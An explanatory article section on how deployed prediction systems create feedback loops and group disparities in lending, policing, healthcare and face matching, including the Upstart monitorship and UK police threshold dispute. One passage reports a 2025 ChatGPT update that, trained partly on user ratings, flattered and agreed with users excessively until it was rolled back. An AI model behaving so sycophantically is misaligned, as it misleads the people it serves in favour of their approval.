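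Retraining can make the blind spot permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme example. Of a lender's applicants, 90% are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type, and all of them would repay. The model has a single setting, which can favour the rare type by any amount from zero to a fixed maximum. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, retraining would move the setting to zero, where everybody gets a loan. But if the first model favours the rare type even slightly, the lender approves only that type. Those borrowers all repay, retraining pushes the setting to its maximum, and the lender never learns that the other 90% would repay too.

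Their remedy keeps refused applicants in the training data. It assigns each one a range for the probability of repayment and trains the model against the least favourable values in that range. In lending simulations, this worked nearly as well as training with every outcome known. But someone has to supply correct ranges, and for applicants far below the cut-off, a range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to help much.

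### Police records and the urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Those officers record the crimes they come across, and the records go into the next forecast. An area can therefore have more recorded crime just because more officers were sent there.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop with an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two areas, and the balls stand for its crime records, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

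Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The share of red balls then settles at a random level, with odds that depend on the starting mix, and further patrols never reveal that the crime rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. Two Oakland neighbourhoods had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If the urn starts with those numbers, the first neighbourhood's share will stay within about 3 points of 62%, so its past record will keep it under heavier patrol indefinitely.

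If the crime rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. With a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B, patrolling in proportion to crime would put the officer in B on 52% of days, but in the long run the officer goes there every day. The officer is slightly more likely to find a crime in B, and each crime found there leads to more visits, which uncover more crime.

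That result describes where the process ends, not how long it takes. With a difference as small as 10% against 11%, it would take practically forever. If A and B started with equal records, A's records would have to grow to roughly 3.5 billion times their initial number before B got 90% of the patrols. If B's rate were 20%, A's records would only have to grow to nine times their initial number.

Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in Oakland based on public health data, which don't depend on where police go. By these estimates, the first neighbourhood should get 56.7% of the patrols. They also removed 1% of the urn's balls each day, to mimic software that favours recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the neighbourhood's share of patrols converged to 100%.

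The proposed correction discards records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. If area A gets 90% of the patrols and area B gets 10%, the city drops 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B.

| Over 1,000 days | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of finding a crime | 10% | 11% |
| Incidents found | 90 | 11 |
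| Share of incidents kept | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents kept | 9 | 9.9 |

The incidents kept are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the crime rates. The method changes only the data that go into the software, so a city could use it on a product it can't inspect. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the forecasts fluctuated wildly and didn't converge to the right ratio. The corrected forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the right ratio. The method also discards about 82 of the city's 101 incidents. Weighting the incidents instead would keep them all, but a few records from rarely visited areas would then have a lot of influence.

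Calls from residents don't depend on patrols, so they weaken the loop. If discovered and reported incidents count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland neighbourhood a long-run share of about 60%, much closer to the correct 56.7%. But this assumes that residents report crime equally readily everywhere, and the reports of fallen trees and broken streets in New York suggest that they don't. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, so if they stop people more readily in one area, that bias stays in the data.

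*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) shows the same tendency in a simulation of Baltimore, where the software spread police less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

### Users who leave

People can also remove themselves from the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using a product that serves them badly. The next version then has less of their speech to learn from. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group of users with a recursion:

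next size = retention × current size + arrivals

Retention is the share of a group that stays each period, and it falls as the model's errors for that group increase. The group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, at arrivals ÷ (1 − retention). With 100 arrivals per period, the group settles at 1,000 if retention is 0.9 and at 500 if it is 0.8. If retention drops from 0.9 to 0.8, about half of the decline in size happens within three periods, as the group shrinks from 1,000 to 900, 820 and then 756.

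A smaller group tends to get a worse model, because training usually minimises average error, in which larger groups count for more. Suppose a setting of −1 suits group A best and +1 suits group B, and the error is the squared distance from the ideal. With equal groups, a setting of 0 gives the lowest average error, and both groups have an error of 1. If A grows to 60% of users, the best setting moves to −0.2, and the errors become 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B. More of B's members leave because of the higher error, and the setting moves further towards A.

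A model that starts out fair can become unfair as it is retrained. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began at the same size and with similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations upset this balance, and after 500 rounds of retraining one group had almost disappeared.

One proposed remedy is to train the model for its worst-served users. The method ignores examples with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In a test of autocomplete software, 1,000 crowdworkers typed tweets in African-American or standard American English and then said whether they would keep using the software. The method raised retention for African-American English from 0.7 to 0.85 and slightly lowered it for standard English. If 100 new users arrived each period, that rise would double the group's long-run size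 from 333 to 667. But the workers answered after a single task, in a dialect the researchers had assigned to them, so the test is weaker evidence about who would really leave than about the software itself.

Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans or criminal justice, because the people it protects may not match the groups that have historically faced discrimination. Junk data can also easily distort its results, because such data produces large errors just as a badly served minority does. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that when the groups are known, equalising their errors kept both represented. Under other fairness rules, even the larger group could shrink badly.

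Departures can also lower a group's error rate when the model hasn't improved for anyone. Suppose half of a group's 1,000 members have an error rate of 10% and the other half 30%, an average of 20%. If half of the members with the 30% rate leave, the average falls to 16.7%. Monitoring the number of users in each group as well would reveal the departures.

### When a correct warning looks like an error

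Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it describes. In the earlier example of HIV prevention, a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the infection, so the warning then looks like a false alarm. This can also create a false disparity between groups.

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients in each of two groups as likely to be readmitted, and 50 in each group would be readmitted without extra care. A follow-up appointment halves the risk. If 80% of the flagged patients in group A get an appointment and 40% in group B do, 30 patients from A and 40 from B are readmitted. The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it appears less reliable for A because only 30% of its warnings there seem correct, against 40% for B. The real disparity is that B gets fewer appointments. A model retrained on this data would learn that A's patients are at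 low risk and might stop flagging them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this underestimation as a risk whenever the training data include successful interventions.

One fix is to check the model only on patients who received no extra treatment, comparing predictions with outcomes at each level of risk. Of 500 untreated patients with a score of 20%, for example, about 100 should have the predicted outcome. The overall error rate among untreated patients is misleading because most of them have low scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the comparison is valid if, among patients with the same score, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to their remaining risk. The comparison can also detect changes if that choice distorts the results by a constant amount over time. To compare groups, a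 hospital would need one of these conditions to hold in each group.

Heavy reliance on a model weakens this check. When simulated clinicians treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, few high-risk patients remained untreated, and a change that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect. Retraining also delayed alarms, sometimes because the updated model had already adapted to the change. The method requires hospitals to keep retraining data separate from monitoring data.

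A later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compared six ways of monitoring a readmission model in simulations. A chart that ignored treatment was the quickest to detect a change in risk for all patients, but one of the slowest in some other cases. Randomising follow-up appointments sped up detection when risk changed for patients who had one, but slowed it when risk changed for patients without one, because randomisation left fewer of them to observe. The most sensitive method looked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup, though its result is harder to interpret than an error rate.

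### What repeated retraining does to groups

Retraining does not always make a loop run away. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which increases their watch time. In the simplest case:

next prediction = s + β × current prediction

Here s is the watch time that comes from the video's quality, and β is the strength of the model's influence. If β is between 0 and 1, the predictions settle at s ÷ (1 − β), whatever the first model predicted. If the influence is stronger, penalizing large predictions during training can still make the predictions settle. So retraining can remove the effect of a bad first model, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

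Hardt also allows β to differ from case to case, which can produce a disparity. If two creators' videos both have an s of 10 minutes, but β is 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other, the predictions settle at 20 and 12.5 minutes. Hardt reports no results for groups, so this disparity is a possibility derived from the formula. The proof also requires outcomes for every kind of case, but a lender that refuses everyone below 660 has none for those applicants. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites two papers in which models trained to be fair became unfair once their use changed the data.

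Language models enter a similar loop when text they generated ends up in training data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies, then five times in a row on biographies it had generated. After each round, they tested how well it identified people's professions and measured the gap between men and women.

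| | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, text continued from real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Gender gap, text written from examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| General knowledge test, real openings | 42.1% | 42.0% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general quality does. The first round supports this, because the gender gap had already grown while the knowledge score had barely changed. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, improved in every round, so a team that watched only perplexity would have missed the problem. But by the fifth round, the knowledge score had dropped enough for any developer to notice. In the second setting, the gap rose at first but had fallen almost to its starting level by the fifth round.

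The experiment is weak evidence about commercial models. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that many alarming results of this kind assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round, and argues that this is unrealistic. The experiment is still a good reason to measure gaps between groups whenever generated text enters the training data.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

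User ratings can also distort a model, as happened with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's accounts of the episode contain no evidence that the update served some groups worse than others.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI rewards a model's answers using several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had already admitted in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

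Before launch, the model did well on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Its user trials normally include thumbs-up ratings, so the company was partly checking the model against the same kind of signal that had distorted it.

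OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although OpenAI responded quickly, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when ratings look good, and to add tests for flattery. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions first and to announce even subtle updates. None of these changes would show whose ratings the model learns from. If one group rates answers far more often than another, the model could learn that group's tastes, and only a breakdown of the ratings by group would reveal this.

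### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct way to learn about missing outcomes is to make some decisions at random. Suppose a lender approves 100 randomly chosen applicants a month whom it would normally refuse, and 40% of them repay. After a year it has made 1,200 of these loans and knows the repayment rate to within about 3 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of those borrowers, the margin is about 9 points. But 720 people have defaulted and now have a debt they couldn't repay. If the lender loses $2,000 on each default and earns $300 on each repaid loan, the loans cost it about $1.3 million overall. Approving only applicants just below the cut-off would be cheaper, but the lender would learn nothing about those far below it.

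Random exploration is much harder to justify in a welfare office, where it means investigating people without grounds for suspicion, than in settings where the extra attention is welcome. For New York's complaint system, *Scaling the Queue* proposes sending inspectors a random sample of low-priority complaints and favouring areas where few complaints have recently led to action. The main drawback there is the extra time inspectors would spend.

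A hospital can instead hold out a random group of patients and hide the model's recommendations from their doctors. This shows what happens without the model's influence, but those patients lose any benefit from it. Feng and colleagues mention the option only for cases where it is ethical. Their 2022 paper cites evidence that one sepsis warning system reduced deaths, and withholding such a system would be hard to defend. Holding out patients is easier to justify with an unproven model, because nobody yet knows whether it helps. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, so a hospital can't expect to avoid this trade-off entirely.

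Outcomes recorded outside the system avoid some of these drawbacks. A lender might obtain credit records that show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, much as health data gave an independent estimate of drug use in Oakland. But those loans may have had different interest rates, and applicants refused by every lender have no loans to observe.

The easiest safeguard is to record how each label came about. The record should include the model version, the score, whether staff saw the score, what they did next, and the case's probability of being selected. Without records of patrol shares, a police force can't apply the urn correction, and without treatment records, a hospital can't tell a prevented readmission from a false alarm. Keeping these records takes some staff time and creates another sensitive file to protect. The record-keeping has to begin at launch, because nobody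 can reliably work out a year later which doctors had seen a score before they acted.

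## What should follow an alarm?

After an alarm, an organisation should confirm the signal, limit the harm, find the cause, choose a remedy, check every group again, and tell those affected. Before launch, it should decide who is responsible for each step, how long they have, and what evidence will show that the step is finished.

### From alarm to remedy

Suppose a lender approves 65% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B, and B's rate then drops to 52%, lowering the adverse impact ratio from 0.92 to 0.80. Staff should first check whether the measurement has changed. For example, if the lender infers race from names and addresses, these inferences may have become less accurate when it entered a new region. Repeating the comparison on new applications also helps, but for a small group this can take months. The lender should therefore set a deadline, perhaps two weeks away, after which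 it treats any unexplained alarm as real.

Before that date, the lender can limit the harm by having staff review every refusal close to the cut-off, or by going back to the previous version of the model, as OpenAI did after its flattering update. Some organisations suspend the system altogether. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which compares faces on camera with a watchlist, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes two studies of the system. Neither found excessive false identifications, which had been the main national concern, but both found that it recognised some groups more reliably than others, and Black men most reliably.

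Staff can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the disparity goes away. In the lender's case, the lender now refuses 80 more of every 1,000 applicants in group B than before. Suppose an analyst notices that applications from one partner website now arrive without the applicant's length of employment, restores the missing values from the original forms, and scores the applications again. If 70 of the 80 extra refusals become approvals, the missing field explains most of the increase. The analyst could then run a frozen copy of the old model on the same applications to see whether an update contributed to the rest.

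The remedy depends on what caused the alarm. Retraining (fitting the model again on new, added or reweighted data) suits only some causes, though it is the obvious response for a technical team.

| Cause | Typical sign | Fitting remedy | Likely effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | missing or garbled values, mostly in one group | repair the data and score those people again | the model learns to treat the fault as normal |
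| Badly placed threshold | scores are sound, but the cut-off puts most errors on one group | move the cut-off, or have staff review cases near it | new scores, with the same question about the cut-off |
| Staff use | people with equal scores get different treatment | change instructions, training or workloads | the model learns from the unequal treatment |
| Population change | sound data, but worse predictions for recent cases | recalibrate, or retrain on recent cases | may help, if enough outcomes are known |
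| Flawed target | accurate predictions of an outcome that measures the wrong thing | choose another target or collect better labels | the model reproduces the flaw more accurately |

In the earlier hospital example, the remedy is to give more follow-up appointments to the group that got fewer. Amsterdam's welfare model may have had a flawed target, because its labels recorded caseworkers' judgements, which may have been biased. More labels from the same caseworkers would not have helped.

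When the population has changed, recalibration may be enough. If people with a score of 20% now default 30% of the time, and the model still ranks applicants correctly, the lender can adjust the scores to match without fitting the whole model again. If the ranking has also become worse, the lender needs to retrain the model so that it learns the new patterns. An update can still help one group and harm another.

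Whatever the remedy, the lender has to measure every group again, including those that had no problem before. It should then write to the people the fault affected and offer them a new decision. In this example it knows who they are because it has scored their applications twice. The offer would be much more useful than an apology on a website to someone who has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

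### Upstart's decision rule

The most detailed public example of such a process comes from Upstart, a US platform that uses a model to decide on loans funded by banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could make loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. In December 2020 the company, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

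Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority counted, on average, the same as others.

The third of the monitor's four reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), sets out a procedure that amounts to this rule:

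1. Compare approval rates and interest rates between each protected group and its comparison group.
2. If a disparity is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05) and the adverse impact ratio is below 0.90, continue. For interest rates, continue if the gap between the group averages is more than 0.30 standard deviations.
3. Establish that the model serves a legitimate business need.
4. Search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.
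5. Reject any alternative that breaks one of the constraints below.
6. Adopt an alternative that passes, if its reduction in the disparity is statistically significant.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, compared the groups without adjusting for differences in creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less harmful substitute. A ratio below 0.90 didn't mean that Upstart had broken the law. The firm had often found such a disparity for at least one group in other lenders' models.

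An alternative had to satisfy these constraints:

- Its performance must not be meaningfully worse than that of the existing model, which the monitor called the baseline.
- It must pass the usual checks on a model's reliability.
- It must not create a new significant disparity for another protected group.
- It must not significantly worsen an existing one.
- It must not become meaningfully less accurate for another group while helping the first.

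If several alternatives passed, the monitor would choose between them case by case.

The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Women had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Hispanic applicants had a higher approval rate than the comparison group in early 2021 and a lower one a year later, but their ratio also stayed above 0.90. The rule left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the monitor's estimates of who belonged to those groups were too unreliable.

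No single input seemed to be the cause. The monitor tested whether any variable was useful to the model mainly as a proxy for race, sex or age. It found no evidence that any was, although it could not test combinations of variables inside the model. It therefore searched for a better overall model by removing different sets of variables and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. It focused mostly on two of the resulting models.

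| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Expected annual return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

The points are measured on Upstart's own error measure, which combines the risk of default with the risk of early repayment and whose details the monitor kept confidential. Model 4 would have brought every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor judged its error too high. Model 2 would have narrowed the gap for Black applicants, apparently without reaching 0.90. It was as good as the baseline at predicting default alone, so there was little reason to fear that using it would lead to loans for many more people who couldn't repay.

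The profit figures are rough because they treat the baseline's predictions as true, although the monitor found that all three models overestimated default. They also leave out income from people the models would refuse but who would have repaid. Upstart would have earned more under either alternative because it receives a fee for each accepted loan, while its partners would have borne the expected loss.

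Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished. Relman Colfax therefore never recommended adopting Model 2, and instead asked Upstart to apply the method to its current model and later updates. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), adds that the monitor had not yet checked whether Model 2 was less accurate for other groups, so Model 2 had not passed every constraint.

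The monitor reported the disparity in November 2021 and described Model 2 in September 2022. If a model changes more often than that, a ten-month search will often finish too late. The practical solution is for the company to compare alternatives as part of each update, before it releases the new version. Upstart agreed to improve its testing before every update.

### The impasse over accuracy

The two sides could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative was accurate enough. Both used cross-validation, which divides past loans into equal portions and tests the model on each portion after training it on the others. The monitor used five portions and found that the baseline's average error had a standard error of 10 points. It accepted any alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the baseline's, a range with a 68% chance of containing the baseline's own result on similar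 data. This range included Model 2 but not Model 4.

Upstart instead compared the two models directly on each portion, using at least 15 comparisons. This invented example shows why the methods can disagree.

| Portion | Baseline's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 3 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| 4 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 5 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
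| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| Standard error of the average | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.3 |

The alternative passes under the monitor's method, because its average is only 5 points from the baseline's and the standard error is 7.1. It fails under Upstart's method, because it did worse than the baseline on every portion and the difference is many times its standard error. Upstart's method compares the two models directly, which removes the variation caused by some portions being harder for both models to predict.

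The monitor argued that a difference can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. By deploying the baseline, Upstart had accepted that its error might be 10 or even 20 points higher than average. The monitor also tested how a difference on past data carries over to later loans by training a simplified baseline and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of the five portions. This result is suggestive, but the test wasn't purely a forecast, because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables the alternative should drop.

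The monitor also argued that a company that insists on equal accuracy will seldom adopt an alternative. Developers tune the baseline to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative usually scores at least slightly worse. The monitor warned that under such a strict rule, even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Some lenders accept a fixed loss, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy score.

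Upstart replied that, unlike a bank, it depends on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, and that the monitor's approach would compromise its models too much. It also said that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, a claim the monitor did not verify. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, because the law on disparate impact did not settle the question.

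Upstart had the better method for finding out which model was more accurate. The monitor's range narrows as the measurement improves. With 15 portions, it would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just have passed. But the accuracy loss a business can accept shouldn't depend on how many times somebody ran a test. Upstart's ordinary practice also suggests that 4.8 points mattered to the company, since it typically made an update if it improved the error by at least one point.

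But the monitor was right that statistical significance can't determine how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. The parties could have agreed on a maximum loss before seeing any alternatives, then used Upstart's direct comparison to check whether a model stayed within it. Model 2's estimated loss of 3.6% of partners' expected profit would have been acceptable under a 5% limit but not under a 2% limit. People would still have disagreed about the limit, but they would have been openly debating who should pay how much for fairer lending.

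By March 2024 Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger and the remaining constraints. It had also developed a stronger search method, in which a second model detects disparities and steers the first to reduce them. Citing its operating costs, Upstart planned to use this method against a disparity in approvals only when the ratio fell below 0.80, while the monitor wanted it used below 0.90. A ratio of 0.85 would therefore trigger a search with the more traditional method.

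Upstart separately planned to use the stronger method if its model overestimated defaults for a protected group. The monitor called such overestimation a serious risk but a different problem from disparities in approvals. A model can predict every group's defaults accurately and still produce a disparity in approvals that another model would reduce. Upstart also proposed a lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they couldn't collaborate on or endorse it.

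### Face matching in the UK police database

British police use a different kind of matching system, and the dispute over it centred on the threshold. Officers compare an image of an unknown person, for instance from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns the most similar faces whose scores exceed the threshold. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which provides the system.

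The ministry commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, and published the results on 4 December 2025 in *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images. When a volunteer wasn't in the database, any match was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so the combined figure understated the problem for Black women.

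| Threshold | Correct match found, all volunteers | Correct match found, Black men | False positive rate, white women | False positive rate, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 3.2% | 38.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the ratio of false matches between Black and white women, roughly 100 to one, is very imprecise because there were so few for white women, but the difference between the groups is much better established. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove nearly nine tenths of the false matches for Black women and lower the overall rate of correct matches by 1.6 percentage points. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the software misses 17% of the Black men who are in the database, compared with 1% of the Asian men. A higher threshold therefore replaces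 one disparity with another. The harms differ, because a missed match can leave a crime unsolved and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

That innocent person is in the custody database and is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the image. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of these false matches. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of the false matches.

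Police had known about the disparity for over a year before the public did. The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of them that October, according to a written parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that police chiefs learned of the disparity in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

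At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. This figure counts any match, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept more than nine tenths of the correct matches. Either many of the lost matches were false, or security camera images are so much poorer than the laboratory's that correct matches also score low. The council could have found out by checking, in a few hundred of the affected searches, how many of the lost matches officers had confirmed with other evidence.

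The council could also have tried a smaller increase, or kept the higher threshold and allowed lower-scoring matches only for serious crimes, with an extra check. Or it could have asked for newer software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, but a buyer would need an independent test before relying on that claim.

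The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says the operational setting finds over 99% of correct matches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below achieved that rate, and the disparities are large at those thresholds.

Officials defend the system by pointing to human review. A trained user and an investigating officer must examine every possible match, and they need other evidence before they act. These checks probably stop many errors, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. However, nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results can't show whether reviewers remove the disparity. The checks were also in place before the test, and reissuing the guidance did not change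 the software's errors.

The more substantial remedy is a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same test images, the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Differences appeared outside that range, such as at a much higher threshold, where it found the correct match for 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The test images were easy, since the old software also ranked the correct person first in over 99.9% of these searches, so operational tests on poor images matter more. In March 2026 Jones said that police would carry out these tests "in the coming months" and then decisions would follow about introducing the system.

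### Who decided, by when, and on what evidence

| | Upstart | UK police database |
|---|---|---|
| Who measured the disparity | independent monitor | independent laboratory |
| Who could change the system | Upstart | a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces; the Home Office buys the software |
| Deadline for the remedy | "a reasonable amount of time" | no date in the minister's answers |
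| What ended the matter | the monitor's agreement concluded without a settlement | still open in March 2026 |

In both cases, outsiders measured the disparity competently, but the people running the system kept the power to decide what to do about it. Upstart at least had to answer a monitor that published its disagreement. The Home Office did not tell the data protection regulator, the ICO, about the police findings until the week before the ICO issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025. In the statement, the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office.

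Responsibility for the police system was also divided. *Police*, another parliamentary answer from the Home Office, explains that the ministry commissioned the test as the provider, while the forces, as users, had the legal duty to consider equality. The chiefs' council led training and guidance. Jones says the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, so the choice fell to a police chief, whose colleagues stood to lose leads. Nobody in that arrangement represented the people whose faces the software was wrongly returning. The APCC, the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

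The police inspectorate is the body most likely to produce the missing evidence. The government asked it to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, in an inspection due to begin by the end of March 2026. The Home Office promises to monitor the replacement's fairness in use but leaves any change to the settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy". A firmer commitment would set a maximum false positive rate for each group and require the chief constable to raise the threshold within a set number of days if the software exceeded that rate. Anyone who wanted to lower the threshold again would have to show how many correct matches the police had lost.

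Agreeing to a recommendation isn't enough to close an alarm. The ICO made 107 recommendations after auditing five forces' use of facial recognition, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Showing that a recommendation about bias has worked requires a new measurement for every group, at the setting in use.

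## Does retraining remove the disparity?

Retraining sometimes removes the disparity. Before-and-after measurements exist for surgical risk models tested on US veterans' records, Amsterdam's welfare model, and commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. Changing the model or its data narrowed some gaps and left others unchanged, and in Amsterdam one gap came back in the opposite direction.

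### Ten years of veterans' surgery

Davis and colleagues worked with 1,739,666 surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals. Using cases from 2013, they trained models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They then scored every case from 2014 to 2023 and checked the results each quarter, for women and men and for Black and white patients. They left one copy of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its predictions drifted.

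The rule for changing it looked only at all patients together. Software compared predicted risks with actual outcomes and raised an alert when the mismatch grew. A statistical test then chose the mildest correction that would help. It could keep the model, shift all its scores, stretch them as well, or bend them more flexibly. Shifting and stretching follow this formula:

ln[new ÷ (1 − new)] = a + b × ln[old ÷ (1 − old)]

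Here "old" and "new" are a patient's risk before and after the correction. The term a shifts the scores, and b stretches them. If a is −0.3 and b is 1, a risk of 10% becomes 7.6%. The readmission model flagged patients above 8.8%, so this patient would no longer be flagged. The correction depends only on the old score, so a woman and a man with the same old score will have the same new score. It can change a gap in error rates only by moving people across the cut-off.

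Over the ten years, the procedure corrected the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Women's share of cases rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. The table shows the difference in accuracy between women and men over that period.

| Model | Gap in 2013 | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 9.6 points | widened | returned to near its 2013 size |
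| Mortality | 12.5 points | widened | widened less |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | widened | no detectable difference from the original |

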